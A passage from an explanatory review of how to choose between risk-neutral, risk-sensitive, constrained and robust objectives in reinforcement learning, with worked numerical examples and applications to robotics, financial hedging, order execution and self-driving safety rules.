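| Robust | OMPO | Four-legged robot walks; one-legged robot hops | Changes in gravity and wind; changes in body shape | Performance fell significantly |
| Robust | RSC, ATLA, DBC | Robot arm opens a door or lifts an object | Changes in the position and appearance of objects | RSC held up better than the other two |
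| Safe | CRPO, PCRPO | Two-legged robot walks within safety limits | Noise in actions, observed costs or observations | CRPO got worse quickly; PCRPO improved with noisy actions or costs but earned less with noisy observations |

Algorithms of all three types, including those designed for robustness, lost performance under some disturbance. Gu and colleagues tested each type on different tasks with different disturbances, so their results can't be used to rank the types. They did not test any risk-sensitive algorithm, and they mention CVaR only as a possible way to measure robustness.

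Comparisons within a single task are more informative. PPO's performance fell most when the noise appeared only after training, which suggests that training with a disturbance helps. In another test, Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose false observations for PPO, based on the task, the current state and the reward. This reduced PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did, so a policy that copes with random disturbances may still be vulnerable to deliberate ones.

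Newer comparisons, such as *RobustRLlib* and Kwon and colleagues' tests on simulated patients, are fairer because each tested all its algorithms under the same changes to the environment. But neither compared all four objectives. To do that, researchers would have to train all four types of agent on the same task, apply the same changes, and record average returns, worst returns and safety violations for each.

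## Questions that decide between the four

Without an experiment comparing all four objectives on the same task, a designer has to choose one based on the features of the problem. Published guidance helps identify those features but rarely links them to an objective.

### How far published guidance goes

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, classified 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 by how they handle risk. The most common approach, used in 18 papers, was to limit cost. The table shows part of their count by field. A paper with experiments in several fields counts once in each.

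| Approach | Toy problems | Engineering | Computer science | Economics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on cost | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return minus a weighted risk term | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential of the return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts measure how often researchers tried each approach, not how well it worked, and the last two columns are based on a handful of papers, so the table is weak evidence that limits suit engineering but not economics. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also included only papers from AI-related venues, which excludes much of the work in finance and medicine.

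The zero counts for worst-case methods are even weaker evidence. The search covered "safe" reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning combined with "risk sensitive" or "risk management", but not the word "robust", so it could easily have missed papers on robust methods. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues themselves suggest worst-case criteria for problems where lives are at stake.

The list of eleven questions for identifying risks by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues is more useful to a designer. The questions include which situations the agent must avoid at all costs, whether avoiding them matters more than reaching the goal, and whether the sensors and motors are accurate. The designer then describes each risk by attributes such as its severity, its frequency and whether the agent can recover from it. This produces a list of risks but not a choice of objective, and the researchers acknowledge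 that they do not yet have a sound method for the process.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez offer a four-stage checklist: specify the task, gather data and expert knowledge, train the policy, and add a safety layer. It is a good project plan, but it has no rule for cases where robustness, constraints and safe exploration conflict, even though they expect most designers to need all three together.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. One is that the owners of a system are often unclear about what they want to optimise. They also often take safety limits for granted and never state them.

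The first of the seven questions below cover what the owner wants, which data cannot settle. The next cover what the designer knows about the world, and the last cover what the available data and budget allow.

### Can anyone put a price on the harm?

If a delivery robot sometimes breaks $20 parcels, the designer can subtract $20 from the reward for each one and keep a single objective. If a law or contract limits how often the robot may enter a closed corridor, or if nobody has the authority to weigh a harm against profit, the designer should use a constraint.

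Third, people may know only roughly how many points to deduct for the harm. Reward-robust reinforcement learning maximises the return under the worst reward function in a set. In the four-policy example, suppose the deduction for an incident is between 300 and 1,200 points. The worst case for every policy is 1,200, which gives scores of 30, 52, 29 and 49 for A to D, so the operator chooses B. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* treats this problem and the constrained one as special cases of a single worst-case problem. The limit in the constrained problem corresponds to a deduction for any excess, and that deduction can be arbitrarily large.

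A constraint is harder to justify if the limit is negotiable. Recording the harm separately from the reward is still useful, because the owner can then see how much harm the agent causes to gain more reward.

### Do gains and losses average out for whoever bears them?

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 3,000 chance of destroying itself each day and works 300 days a year. A company that keeps 1,000 of these robots running will lose about 100 a year and can budget for replacements, so expected return is a reasonable objective. A courier who has put all her savings into one robot has about a 10% chance of losing her business each year, so she has reason to use a risk measure even though the robot and the probabilities are the same.

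Either choice could change. If all the company's robots run the same software, one fault could destroy hundreds on the same day, and the losses would no longer average out. If the courier can buy insurance, she can replace the risk of a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium and go back to maximising her average profit.

Some people may also bear the losses while others get the gains. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a recommender system must work for every user and a factory controller for every robot, not just on average, and they suggest using CVaR. The designer would then have to average over the worst-served tenth of users rather than the worst tenth of runs, because the worst runs may be spread across all users.

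The level α is hard to choose because people often cannot state their risk preferences precisely. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes inferring these preferences from past decisions. For example, if an operator trusts the nominal model, uses CVaR and chooses policy B over policy A, their α must be below 30%, the level at which the two policies tie. But past decisions can reflect habit or mistaken beliefs about the probabilities as well as risk preferences.

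### Is the danger chance or a wrong model?

A risk measure can account for the randomness in a model the designer trusts. If the main worry is that the model is wrong, the robust objective is the better choice.

A simple way to test a policy's robustness is to change the simulator and see whether the policy still works. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained policies on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and walking on four legs, then varied physical properties such as the pole's length or the ground's friction. In many cases, the policy failed completely.

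This shows that a high average in the nominal model is a poor predictor of performance in other models, but not that worst-case training is the remedy. If a policy performs almost as well across all plausible models, the designer can keep the simpler objective. The robust objective is also of little use if nobody can say which models are plausible.

### Can the agent adapt before the environment changes again?

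When the environment changes over time, the choice between risk-neutral and robust reinforcement learning depends on how quickly the agent relearns compared with how often the changes come. Suppose an agent needs 200 runs to adjust to a change. If a change comes every 10,000 runs, the policy is out of date only 2% of the time, and an agent that keeps learning can maximise expected return. If a change comes every 300 runs, the policy is out of date two-thirds of the time, and a robust policy that never adapts may do better.

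Some systems are too slow for an agent to adapt at all. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention applications where the time between decisions is an hour or even several months. At one decision a month, 200 decisions take almost 17 years.

An agent that can measure changes in its environment does not need a robust policy to handle them, even if they are frequent. For example, a robot with a sensor for wet floors can learn to drive differently on wet and dry floors. Relearning after each change is a poor choice if the mistakes made while relearning are dangerous, even if changes are rare.

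### Where does the agent learn?

In a simulator, the agent can break rules without hurting anyone, so the designer can use any of the four objectives. The main concern is that the simulator differs from the real world, which is a reason to favour robust training.

An agent that learns from records cannot cause harm during training either. But the records show only what the previous controller did, and safety violations are usually very rare in them, so the agent may have no data on the actions that would cause an accident. This favours staying close to recorded behaviour or assuming the worst about actions the records don't cover. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez recommend imitating the records if they come from an expert, and using offline reinforcement learning if their quality is mixed.

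If the agent learns in the real world, a limit must hold throughout training, not only at the end. The designer therefore needs a safe starting policy and either a shield or a person who can intervene. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider human intervention the best protection where it is feasible. It isn't feasible if the system moves too fast for a person to react in time. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 metres before a supervisor with a one-second reaction time can respond.

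### Are there enough bad events to estimate a tail?

If an agent completes n independent runs without a bad event, the 95% upper confidence limit on that event's probability is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the probability could still be as high as 0.3%. To rule out a probability above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the designer needs about 30,000 clean runs.

With less data than this, the estimated CVaR can look good because the disaster has not happened yet. Rules derived from physics, such as a minimum braking distance, are then a better basis for safety than a risk measure. A designer can return to CVaR if a realistic simulator can produce many accidents, or if near misses are common and reliably indicate how often accidents happen.

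Research on safe reinforcement learning offers little evidence about very rare events. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found 178 risks in the 72 papers they examined. They could not determine how often 35 of these risks occurred. Each of the other 143 had a probability of at least 1% when the agent took an action that could trigger it.

### What does caution cost?

A designer should also train a risk-neutral policy, even if nobody intends to use it, because comparing it with the more cautious policies shows how much return they give up. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting the average return, CVaR, worst-case performance and violations of each constraint side by side.

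In a budgeted MDP, the agent learns a policy for every level of the limit, and the owner picks one after seeing the results. In the example of the four policies, relaxing the limit on incidents from 0.5% to 2% gains 14 points per percentage point, but relaxing it from 2% to 5% gains fewer than 5 per percentage point.

These figures are useful if the owner may choose the limit. If the law sets it, a high cost is a reason to buy better brakes or leave the task to people, not to relax the limit.

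### Combining objectives

The answers will often point to different objectives. A designer can combine them, but each combination needs more assumptions or more computation.

| Combination | What it adds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return with a limit on the CVaR of costs | Control over the worst costs, not just the average | Enough bad events, and repeated training as the algorithm adjusts a price and a threshold |
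| Robust CMDP | A limit that holds in every model in the set | An uncertainty set, a policy that meets the limit in all its models, and a search for the worst models |
| Robust CVaR | Caution about both chance and the model | An uncertainty set and a method for optimising CVaR |
| Risk-neutral policy with a shield | Protection during learning | A way to recognise danger in advance, and a safe action that is always available |

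#### Limits on CVaR

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, developed a method that can maximise expected return subject to a limit on CVaR. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Fix the price of exceeding the limit and the threshold that defines the worst costs, and train a policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO.
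2. Run the policy and use the results to adjust the price and the threshold.

Each adjustment requires an approximately optimal policy, so the method needs more computation than a risk-neutral one. The theory also assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, using its simplest robot. They added random noise to the robot's actions and compared the method with PPO run without a limit.

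| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press buttons | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Run in a circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Reach goals | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push a box | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Avoiding all rule violations reduced the reward by 89% in the button-pressing task, while the reward more than doubled in the box-pushing task. However, each figure is an average over only ten runs. A policy with a 10% chance of breaking a rule in each run would still have about a 35% chance of completing all ten without breaking one.

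The results also don't show how much CVaR contributed. Lee and colleagues apply it to the costs of individual steps, and in these tasks a step either breaks a rule or doesn't. If 1% of steps break a rule, all of them fall in the worst tenth, so the average over that tenth is 10%. Limiting this CVaR to 10% is therefore the same as setting an ordinary but stricter limit of 1% on the average over all steps.

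CVaR makes more difference with a cost that varies, such as speed. But because Lee and colleagues' method pools steps from all runs, it cannot distinguish a robot that speeds briefly every day from one that speeds all day on one day in ten. A designer who cares about bad days needs the CVaR of a run's total cost.

#### Robust constrained MDPs

A robust CMDP applies both the worst case and the limit:

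maximise the minimum, over all models P in U, of E_P[G], subject to E_P[C] ≤ d for every P in U

If the operator limits incidents to 5% in both the nominal and the shifted model, policies C and D qualify, and they choose C because its lowest mean across the two models is higher than D's. An ordinary 5% limit, which applies only to the nominal model, would have led the operator to choose policy A, which has an incident rate of 15% in the shifted model.

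A policy may have its lowest return in one model and do worst on a safety limit in another. A delivery robot might earn least when parcels are heavy but have the most accidents when the floor is wet. An algorithm therefore has to look for two worst models for each policy, one for return and one for the limit, and more if there are several limits. Enlarging the set of models also leaves fewer policies that meet the limit in all of them.

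A policy trained only for robust returns can still break its limit when conditions change, as the *RobustRLlib* test with the drawer-opening robot arm showed.

#### Robust CVaR

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) look for the policy with the best CVaR under the worst model. They consider an uncertainty set in which the true probability of each transition can be up to K times its nominal value. They argue that the problem then reduces to ordinary CVaR at the stricter level α/K. With α = 10% and K = 2, a designer would optimise CVaR at 5%.

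This is correct for a single step, and for dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure at every step. But Ni and Lai state it for the total over a run, where it can underestimate the danger. In the earlier example, a robot makes ten deliveries a day for 10 points each. With K = 2, every delivery could fail with a probability of 20% instead of 10%, so the lowest mean total is 80. The mean is CVaR at 100%, so the formula gives CVaR at 50%, which is about 83. This is too high because the formula allows the factor of 2 only once per run, while the uncertainty set allows it at every delivery.

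Ni and Lai also suggest solving the problem with the 2015 method of Chow and colleagues, which can return an inferior policy. Like CVaR itself, this uncertainty set leaves out any event that has zero probability under the nominal model.

#### A shield around a risk-neutral policy

A shield lets the designer keep expected return as the objective and rule out certain actions separately. Ordinary algorithms still work, and the extra computation is mainly one check per action. The hard part is building a reliable check. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez explain that it must be possible to detect a violation from the current state and the proposed action, and that some action must lead back to safety.

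An agent can also learn to depend on its shield. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a policy that ignores the constraints may "lazily rely on the watchdog". For example, a robot might drive at full speed towards every wall because the shield always brakes in time. Suppose the shield fails once in 1,000 interventions. It would then fail about every 10 days if the robot triggers it 100 times a day, but only about every 1,000 days if the robot triggers it once a day.

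One remedy is to penalize the agent slightly for each intervention. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a two-level system like this, in which the upper level chooses intermediate goals that earn a high reward and require few interventions. The penalty makes the agent more cautious even where the shield would have worked, so the designer again has to decide how much return to give up.

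## Financial portfolios and hedging

Different problems in finance call for different objectives, although Hosni and Asuai recommend risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for financial portfolios. An investor whose wealth compounds can often keep a risk-neutral algorithm and change the reward. A bank that has sold an option needs a risk measure, while a broker who fills thousands of small orders may hardly need one.

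### When wealth compounds

Suppose an investor with $100 can bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Heads gains 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Staking everything multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 per round on average, so the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150. This mean is high because of a few very lucky sequences. A typical sequence has 50 heads and 50 tails, which multiplies wealth by (1.5 × 0.6)^50 and leaves about 52 cents. The typical growth factor is √0.9, or about 0.95 per round.

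A process like this is called non-ergodic, which means that the average across many investors differs from the average over time for one investor. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) report in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the policies the standard algorithm PPO learned for this game lost less than staking everything, but still lost money in the long run. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the long-run reward per step, doesn't help because it also takes an expectation and would stake everything.

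The remedy is to reward the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth:

reward = log(wealth after the round) − log(wealth before the round)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the total growth factor. If the investor always stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the expected reward per round is

½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f)

This is highest at f = 25%.

| Stake | Mean factor per round | Typical factor per round | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth | Chance of ending above $100 |
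|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1.000 | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.006 | $346 | $186 | 69% |

Gamblers and investors know the rule of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth as the Kelly criterion. If the reward is each period's log return, the agent still maximises the average of a sum, so the ordinary Bellman equation and standard software work.

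If the designer doesn't know how rewards depend on past gains, an algorithm can estimate a suitable transformation from data. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) does this by measuring how the size of rewards changes with the total reward so far. PPO learned a winning policy for the coin game once it trained on the transformed returns. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead maximises a weighted mix of expected reward and long-run growth. Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

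Log wealth is the right reward only if the investor reinvests the gains and plays for a long time. If a trading desk pays out its profits and starts each day with the same limit, its gains add up instead of compounding, and the plain mean is suitable again. Maximising log wealth doesn't rule out heavy losses. Even with a 25% stake, almost one investor in ten has $39 or less after 100 rounds. An institution that could not survive such a loss needs a separate limit on its risk.

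### Expected shortfall in bank regulation

Capital rules impose such a limit on banks. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital, requires banks that use their own risk models to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level. In the notation used here, this is CVaR at 2.5%, with losses counted as positive. This version took effect on 1 January 2023 and was still in the committee's online framework on 29 August 2026. The standards bind a bank only once its national regulator adopts them.

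A bank can't rely on recent calm markets to keep the figure low. It has to find the 12-month period, going back to at least 2007, in which its current portfolio would have lost the most. Since some prices and rates have no records going back that far, the bank calculates the stressed figure from a reduced set of risk factors with long histories and scales it up:

expected shortfall = stressed figure, reduced set × (current figure, full set / current figure, reduced set)

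The ratio must be at least 1. For example, if the stressed figure is $80 million and the current figures are $30 million for the full set and $25 million for the reduced set, the result is $80 million × 30/25 = $96 million.

The calculation thus combines two of the four objectives by applying CVaR within each period and, in effect, taking the worst case over a set of historical periods. For risk factors with too little data to model, the bank uses a stress scenario instead. If it can't provide one that its supervisor accepts, it has to assume the maximum possible loss.

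The rules don't require a trading agent to minimise expected shortfall, but they make it expensive by requiring the bank to hold capital against it. Suppose a bank must hold one dollar of capital for each dollar of expected shortfall, and capital costs 10% a year. A position that adds $1 million of expected shortfall must then earn at least $100,000 a year to be worthwhile. The bank's objective is therefore expected profit minus a charge for tail risk. Finance is unusual in that the bank can estimate this charge from its cost of capital.

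### Deep hedging

A risk measure is harder to avoid in hedging than in any other financial problem. Suppose a bank sells a call option for $5. The option pays its owner the amount by which a share's price exceeds $100. The share costs $100 today and will be worth $110 or $90 with equal probability.

| Strategy | Profit if the price rises | Profit if the price falls | Mean | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
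| No hedge | −$5 | $5 | $0 | −$5 |
| Buy half a share | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Hedging with half a share removes all the risk without changing the mean, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two strategies. If the trade costs 10 cents, the agent prefers not to hedge. If it expects the share price to rise, it will buy as many shares as it can, which is speculation.

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to hedge under a risk measure. Training repeats four steps:

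1. Simulate a batch of price paths.
2. Let the network choose how much of each asset to hold on each day.
3. Calculate the final profit, which is the option's price plus trading gains, minus trading costs and the payment to the option's owner.
4. Adjust the network to improve the risk measure of that profit.

In their main test, the network sold a 30-day call option on a share priced at 100. Once a day, it could trade the share and a contract whose payout depended on the share's volatility. The prices came from the Heston model, in which volatility itself varies randomly, and there were no transaction costs.

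The choice of α affects both what a bank has to charge for an option and how it trades. In this market, the option's textbook price is 1.69. To break even on average over the worst half of outcomes, the seller has to charge 1.94. Breaking even over the worst 1% requires 3.49, more than twice the textbook price. The network trained on the worst half traded much like the textbook strategy, and its results clustered more closely around zero than those of the network trained on the worst 1%, which had smaller extreme losses.

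Buehler and colleagues separately tested the effect of trading costs, using entropic risk. The extra amount the seller had to charge grew roughly as the cost rate to the power 2/3, so an eightfold increase in costs roughly quadrupled it. Theorists had already derived this relationship for simpler markets with one traded asset. The network's results showed nearly the same relationship in the Heston market with two traded assets, for which no earlier result existed.

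The two risk measures also lead to different behaviour after a loss. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) shows that under entropic risk, the best hedge depends only on the market and the current holdings, so an early loss doesn't change later trades. Under expected shortfall, the best hedge also depends on the profit or loss so far, just as the robot's best choice depended on its morning earnings in the earlier example. An agent far below the loss threshold becomes risk-neutral, because every further dollar lost counts the same. It may then stop hedging, which a bank might not want a trading desk to do just after a very bad week.

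### Several risk preferences for one desk

A trading desk often has to satisfy several risk measures at once. Cherrat and colleagues note that a desk reports expected shortfall at levels set by regulators, follows internal limits that combine several levels, and changes its risk aversion over time. In *Deep Hedging* (2022), Murray, Wood and colleagues had already trained one agent for several levels of risk aversion.

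Cherrat and colleagues go further and learn the whole distribution of profit without choosing a preference, then apply the preference as weights on the quantiles. The mean gives every quantile a weight of 1. CVaR at 2.5% gives the worst 2.5% a weight of 40 and the rest 0. An equal mix of CVaR at 2.5% and at 10% gives the worst 2.5% a weight of 25, the next 7.5% a weight of 5, and the rest 0.

Reweighting the quantiles shows how an existing hedge scores under a new preference. Finding the best hedge for that preference still requires more planning, using estimates from the learned distribution. In simulated markets, one method came within 2% of the dynamic programming solutions. As with other CVaR policy gradients, small values of α require larger training batches.

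### Agents compared on the same market data

Risk-adjusted objectives in machine trading predate deep learning. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Moody and Wu as an early example of portfolio optimisation that needed an objective other than the plain sum of rewards.

*Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) compared three distributional agents, C51, QR-DQN and the related IQN, trained on data from a company that sells trading strategies. C51 and IQN became more risk-averse when they maximised CVaR. Lowering α made them even more risk-averse, which confirms that α works as a control on real market data.

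*Deep kernel hedging* (2026) suggests that reducing tail losses is harder than reducing typical errors. On real option data, its method had lower average errors than deep hedging for all three maturities tested, and smaller tail losses. But when the objective was CVaR, the new method did not consistently do better, possibly because recorded prices contain too few extreme cases to show a difference between the methods.

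### Shifting markets and few crises

A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank that measures ten-day losses from one year of data has about 250 overlapping ten-day windows. The worst 2.5% is about six windows, which may all include the same crash. Without overlap, the year has only 25 windows, and 2.5% of these is less than one. A simulator can produce any number of extra paths, but their extreme losses only reflect the simulator's own model.

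*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) trains a hedging agent against two kinds of error in this model. An adversary first gives more weight to the paths on which the agent loses most, then changes the prices along each path in the direction that increases the loss. The first step resembles the adversary behind CVaR, while the second can create price paths that never occurred. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) introduced a version of the second step for hedging.

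For small changes, the worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + ε × sensitivity to price changes + c√τ × standard deviation of losses

Here ε limits how far the adversary can move the paths, τ limits how much it can reweight them, and c depends on how the designer measures reweighting. The middle term penalises a hedge that works only if prices follow the expected paths closely. The last term resembles an ordinary risk penalty.

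Schneider and colleagues also give recent data more weight, a common remedy for drift. They tested the method in a simulated market whose trend and long-run volatility changed steadily over eight periods. They trained the agents on the first five periods, chose settings on the sixth, and tested on the last two. The table shows the tail loss, which is CVaR with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

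| Training | Tail loss, period 7 | Tail loss, period 8 | Mean profit, period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| Ordinary, recent data weighted more | 7.74 | 8.71 | −4.53 |
| Adversary reweights paths | 7.24 | 8.13 | −4.56 |
| Adversary moves paths | 7.05 | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| Adversary does both | 6.64 | 7.27 | −4.57 |
| Adversary does both, recent data weighted more | 6.60 | 7.22 | −4.58 |

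The combined adversary reduced the tail loss in the last period by 19% and the mean profit by only 0.04. Weighting recent data more heavily reduced the tail loss by just 3% on its own. The hedge still deteriorated with robust training. Between the sixth and eighth periods, the tail loss rose by 21% with the combined adversary, compared with 31% with ordinary training.

A second test was closer to real markets, and the gains were less consistent. Schneider and colleagues fitted market models to the prices of five large US stocks and simulated paths from them. They trained the agents on models of 2008–2019 and ran the final test on models of 2024–2025. They generated the training paths in two ways for each stock, which gave ten comparisons. The combined adversary reduced risk in six of them, made no difference in three and increased it in one. Prices fell less severely in the test years than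 in the training years, so this experiment provides little evidence about how the agents would handle a crash worse than any in their training data.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) builds on work by Jaimungal and others that combines risk measures with protection against model error. It applies a risk measure at every step and takes the worst case over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the model. This distance measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, this set can include distributions with losses to which the model gives zero probability. The paper describes earlier work in which Pesenti and Jaimungal optimised portfolios that stay close to a benchmark, and Wu and Jaimungal hedged complex options more robustly.

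Robust training can also help when other traders behave differently from those in training. In 2021, RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, compared two agents in a simulated stock market. RA2-Q learns several sets of value estimates and avoids actions for which the estimates vary widely. RA3-Q does the same but also trains against an adversary. The comparison used the Sharpe ratio, which is the return divided by its standard deviation.

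| Change after training | RA2-Q | RA3-Q |
|---|---|---|
| RA3-Q's own adversary joins the market | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Traders who act at random join the market | 0.95 | 1.07 |

The first row favours RA3-Q because it was trained against the same adversary. The second row is a fairer test of unfamiliar conditions, and there its advantage falls from 77% to 12%.

### Order execution

Order execution requires an agent to buy or sell a given number of shares at a good price. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to market movements.

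Suppose selling 100,000 shares at once costs $20,000 for certain, because the sale lowers the price. Selling them over a day costs $5,000 on average, but market movements add a normally distributed gain or loss with a standard deviation of $40,000.

A broker who bears the cost of 400 unrelated orders a year saves an expected $6 million by selling slowly, with a standard deviation of only $0.8 million. The broker is almost certain to save money, so it can use a risk-neutral objective. A family selling its only large shareholding may reasonably prefer to sell at once, because selling slowly carries a 35% chance of paying more than $20,000 and an average cost of about $98,500 in the worst 2.5% of cases.

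If all 400 orders were sales on the same day and their prices moved together, the standard deviation of the total would be $16 million. A broker can therefore use the mean for everyday orders but needs a limit on its total exposure in one direction. If the clients bear the cost, the choice should depend on each client's tolerance for risk.

### Backtests and live trading

All the trading and hedging results above come from simulators or recorded prices. A backtest, which runs a strategy on recorded prices, can overstate the strategy's live performance in several ways.

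Recorded prices don't react to the agent's trades. Cherrat and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has no effect on the market, which is reasonable for small trades in a busy market but wrong for an agent selling 100,000 shares. A simulator with other traders can include such reactions if it models those traders correctly.

Another problem is selection. Suppose a team tests 100 independent strategies with no skill on one year of data. The annual Sharpe ratio of each has a standard error of about 1, so the best will score about 2.5 by luck. Each random seed, network size and value of α the team tries counts as another attempt. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping the final test period out of every choice of settings, as Schneider and colleagues did. But a team that keeps revising its method after looking at the test results will eventually fit that period too.

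Real option data don't remove either problem. Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) trained and tested an agent directly on S&P 500 option data. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) follows that study and includes "regime fragility" in its subtitle.

Evidence of live use has to come from trading records, not from the researchers' employers. J.P. Morgan staff helped write both papers called *Deep Hedging*, but those papers demonstrate their methods in simulated markets, and the 2018 paper includes a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the bank's. Capital rules don't supply this evidence either, because the tests they require check the model that measures risk, not the agent that chooses trades. Under a chapter published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors must approve internal models desk by desk, and each desk must keep passing tests of how well its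 model explains its profits and losses.

A firm can first test the agent by running it on live prices without placing orders. This shows whether the strategy works on data that nobody could have used to design it, but not how the market reacts to its trades. To learn that, the firm has to place real orders, starting with amounts it can afford to lose. A successful year of live trading may not include a crisis, so it provides little evidence about the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

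## Autonomous driving

Hosni and Asuai place driving under both safe and robust reinforcement learning. Research on driving suggests a third arrangement, in which different parts of the system have different objectives, because serious crashes are too rare for an agent to learn about from experience. Engineers also can't write rules that cover ordinary driving, since it varies too much.

### Why the penalty for a crash gets out of hand

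The simplest approach is to keep expected return and give crashes a large penalty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that this breaks down when crashes have to be very rare:

1. Suppose a normal run returns between −1 and 1, a run with a crash returns −r, and crashes have probability p.
2. Crashes then lower the expected return by about p × r.
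3. If p × r is much smaller than 1, reckless driving can gain more than it loses. To keep the crash probability down to p, the designer needs a penalty r much larger than 1/p.
4. The variance of the return is about p × r². With r above 1/p, the variance is also above 1/p.

If the target is one crash in a billion runs, both the penalty and the variance have to exceed a billion.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for overtaking a slow car and −1 for staying behind it. A cautious policy overtakes in 80% of runs and never crashes, so its mean is 0.6. A reckless policy overtakes in 95% of runs but crashes once in a million runs, so its mean before any crash penalty is 0.9. The agent will choose the reckless policy until the crash penalty r exceeds 0.3 / 0.000001 = 300,000.

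When the crash penalty r is 1,000,000, the reckless policy's mean return drops to −0.1, so the cautious policy is better. But the standard deviation of the reckless policy's return is about 1,000, so estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 million runs, compared with 19 if there were no crashes. A batch of 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the reckless policy looks better.

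Engineers often make learning less noisy by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, from each run's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this does not help here because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

A risk measure doesn't solve the problem either. CVaR at 1% ranks the cautious policy above the reckless one, but it scores the cautious policy −1, the same as a policy that never overtakes. The agent still has to see a crash before it can tell the cautious and reckless policies apart.

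### Learned goals inside fixed rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take safety out of the reward and divide the driving between two components. A learned policy chooses what they call "Desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that does not learn then looks for the path that best fits these choices while obeying hard rules. The path must stay on the road and away from where another car is likely to be at about the same time.

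The learned policy now only has to drive comfortably and make progress. Whether a lane change worked is clear within seconds, so the reward doesn't need an enormous penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also split each decision into smaller ones, such as whether to change lanes and then whether to speed up. For some of these, the agent needs to look only 20 to 30 steps ahead instead of about 250, which reduces the variance further.

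The method was demonstrated on a "double merge", where cars join a road from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. The policy first imitated human drivers and then improved through self-play in a simulator. The demonstration used proprietary software and included no comparison with other methods, so the case for this design rests mainly on the variance argument.

The hard rules also relied on predictions, so a path that obeyed every rule could still end in a crash if the car in front braked harder than the planner predicted.

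### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year later, the same researchers replaced these predictions with worst-case assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* describes RSS as a way to express implicit rules of the road, such as keeping a safe distance, mathematically.

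Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims for a car never to cause an accident and to leave enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

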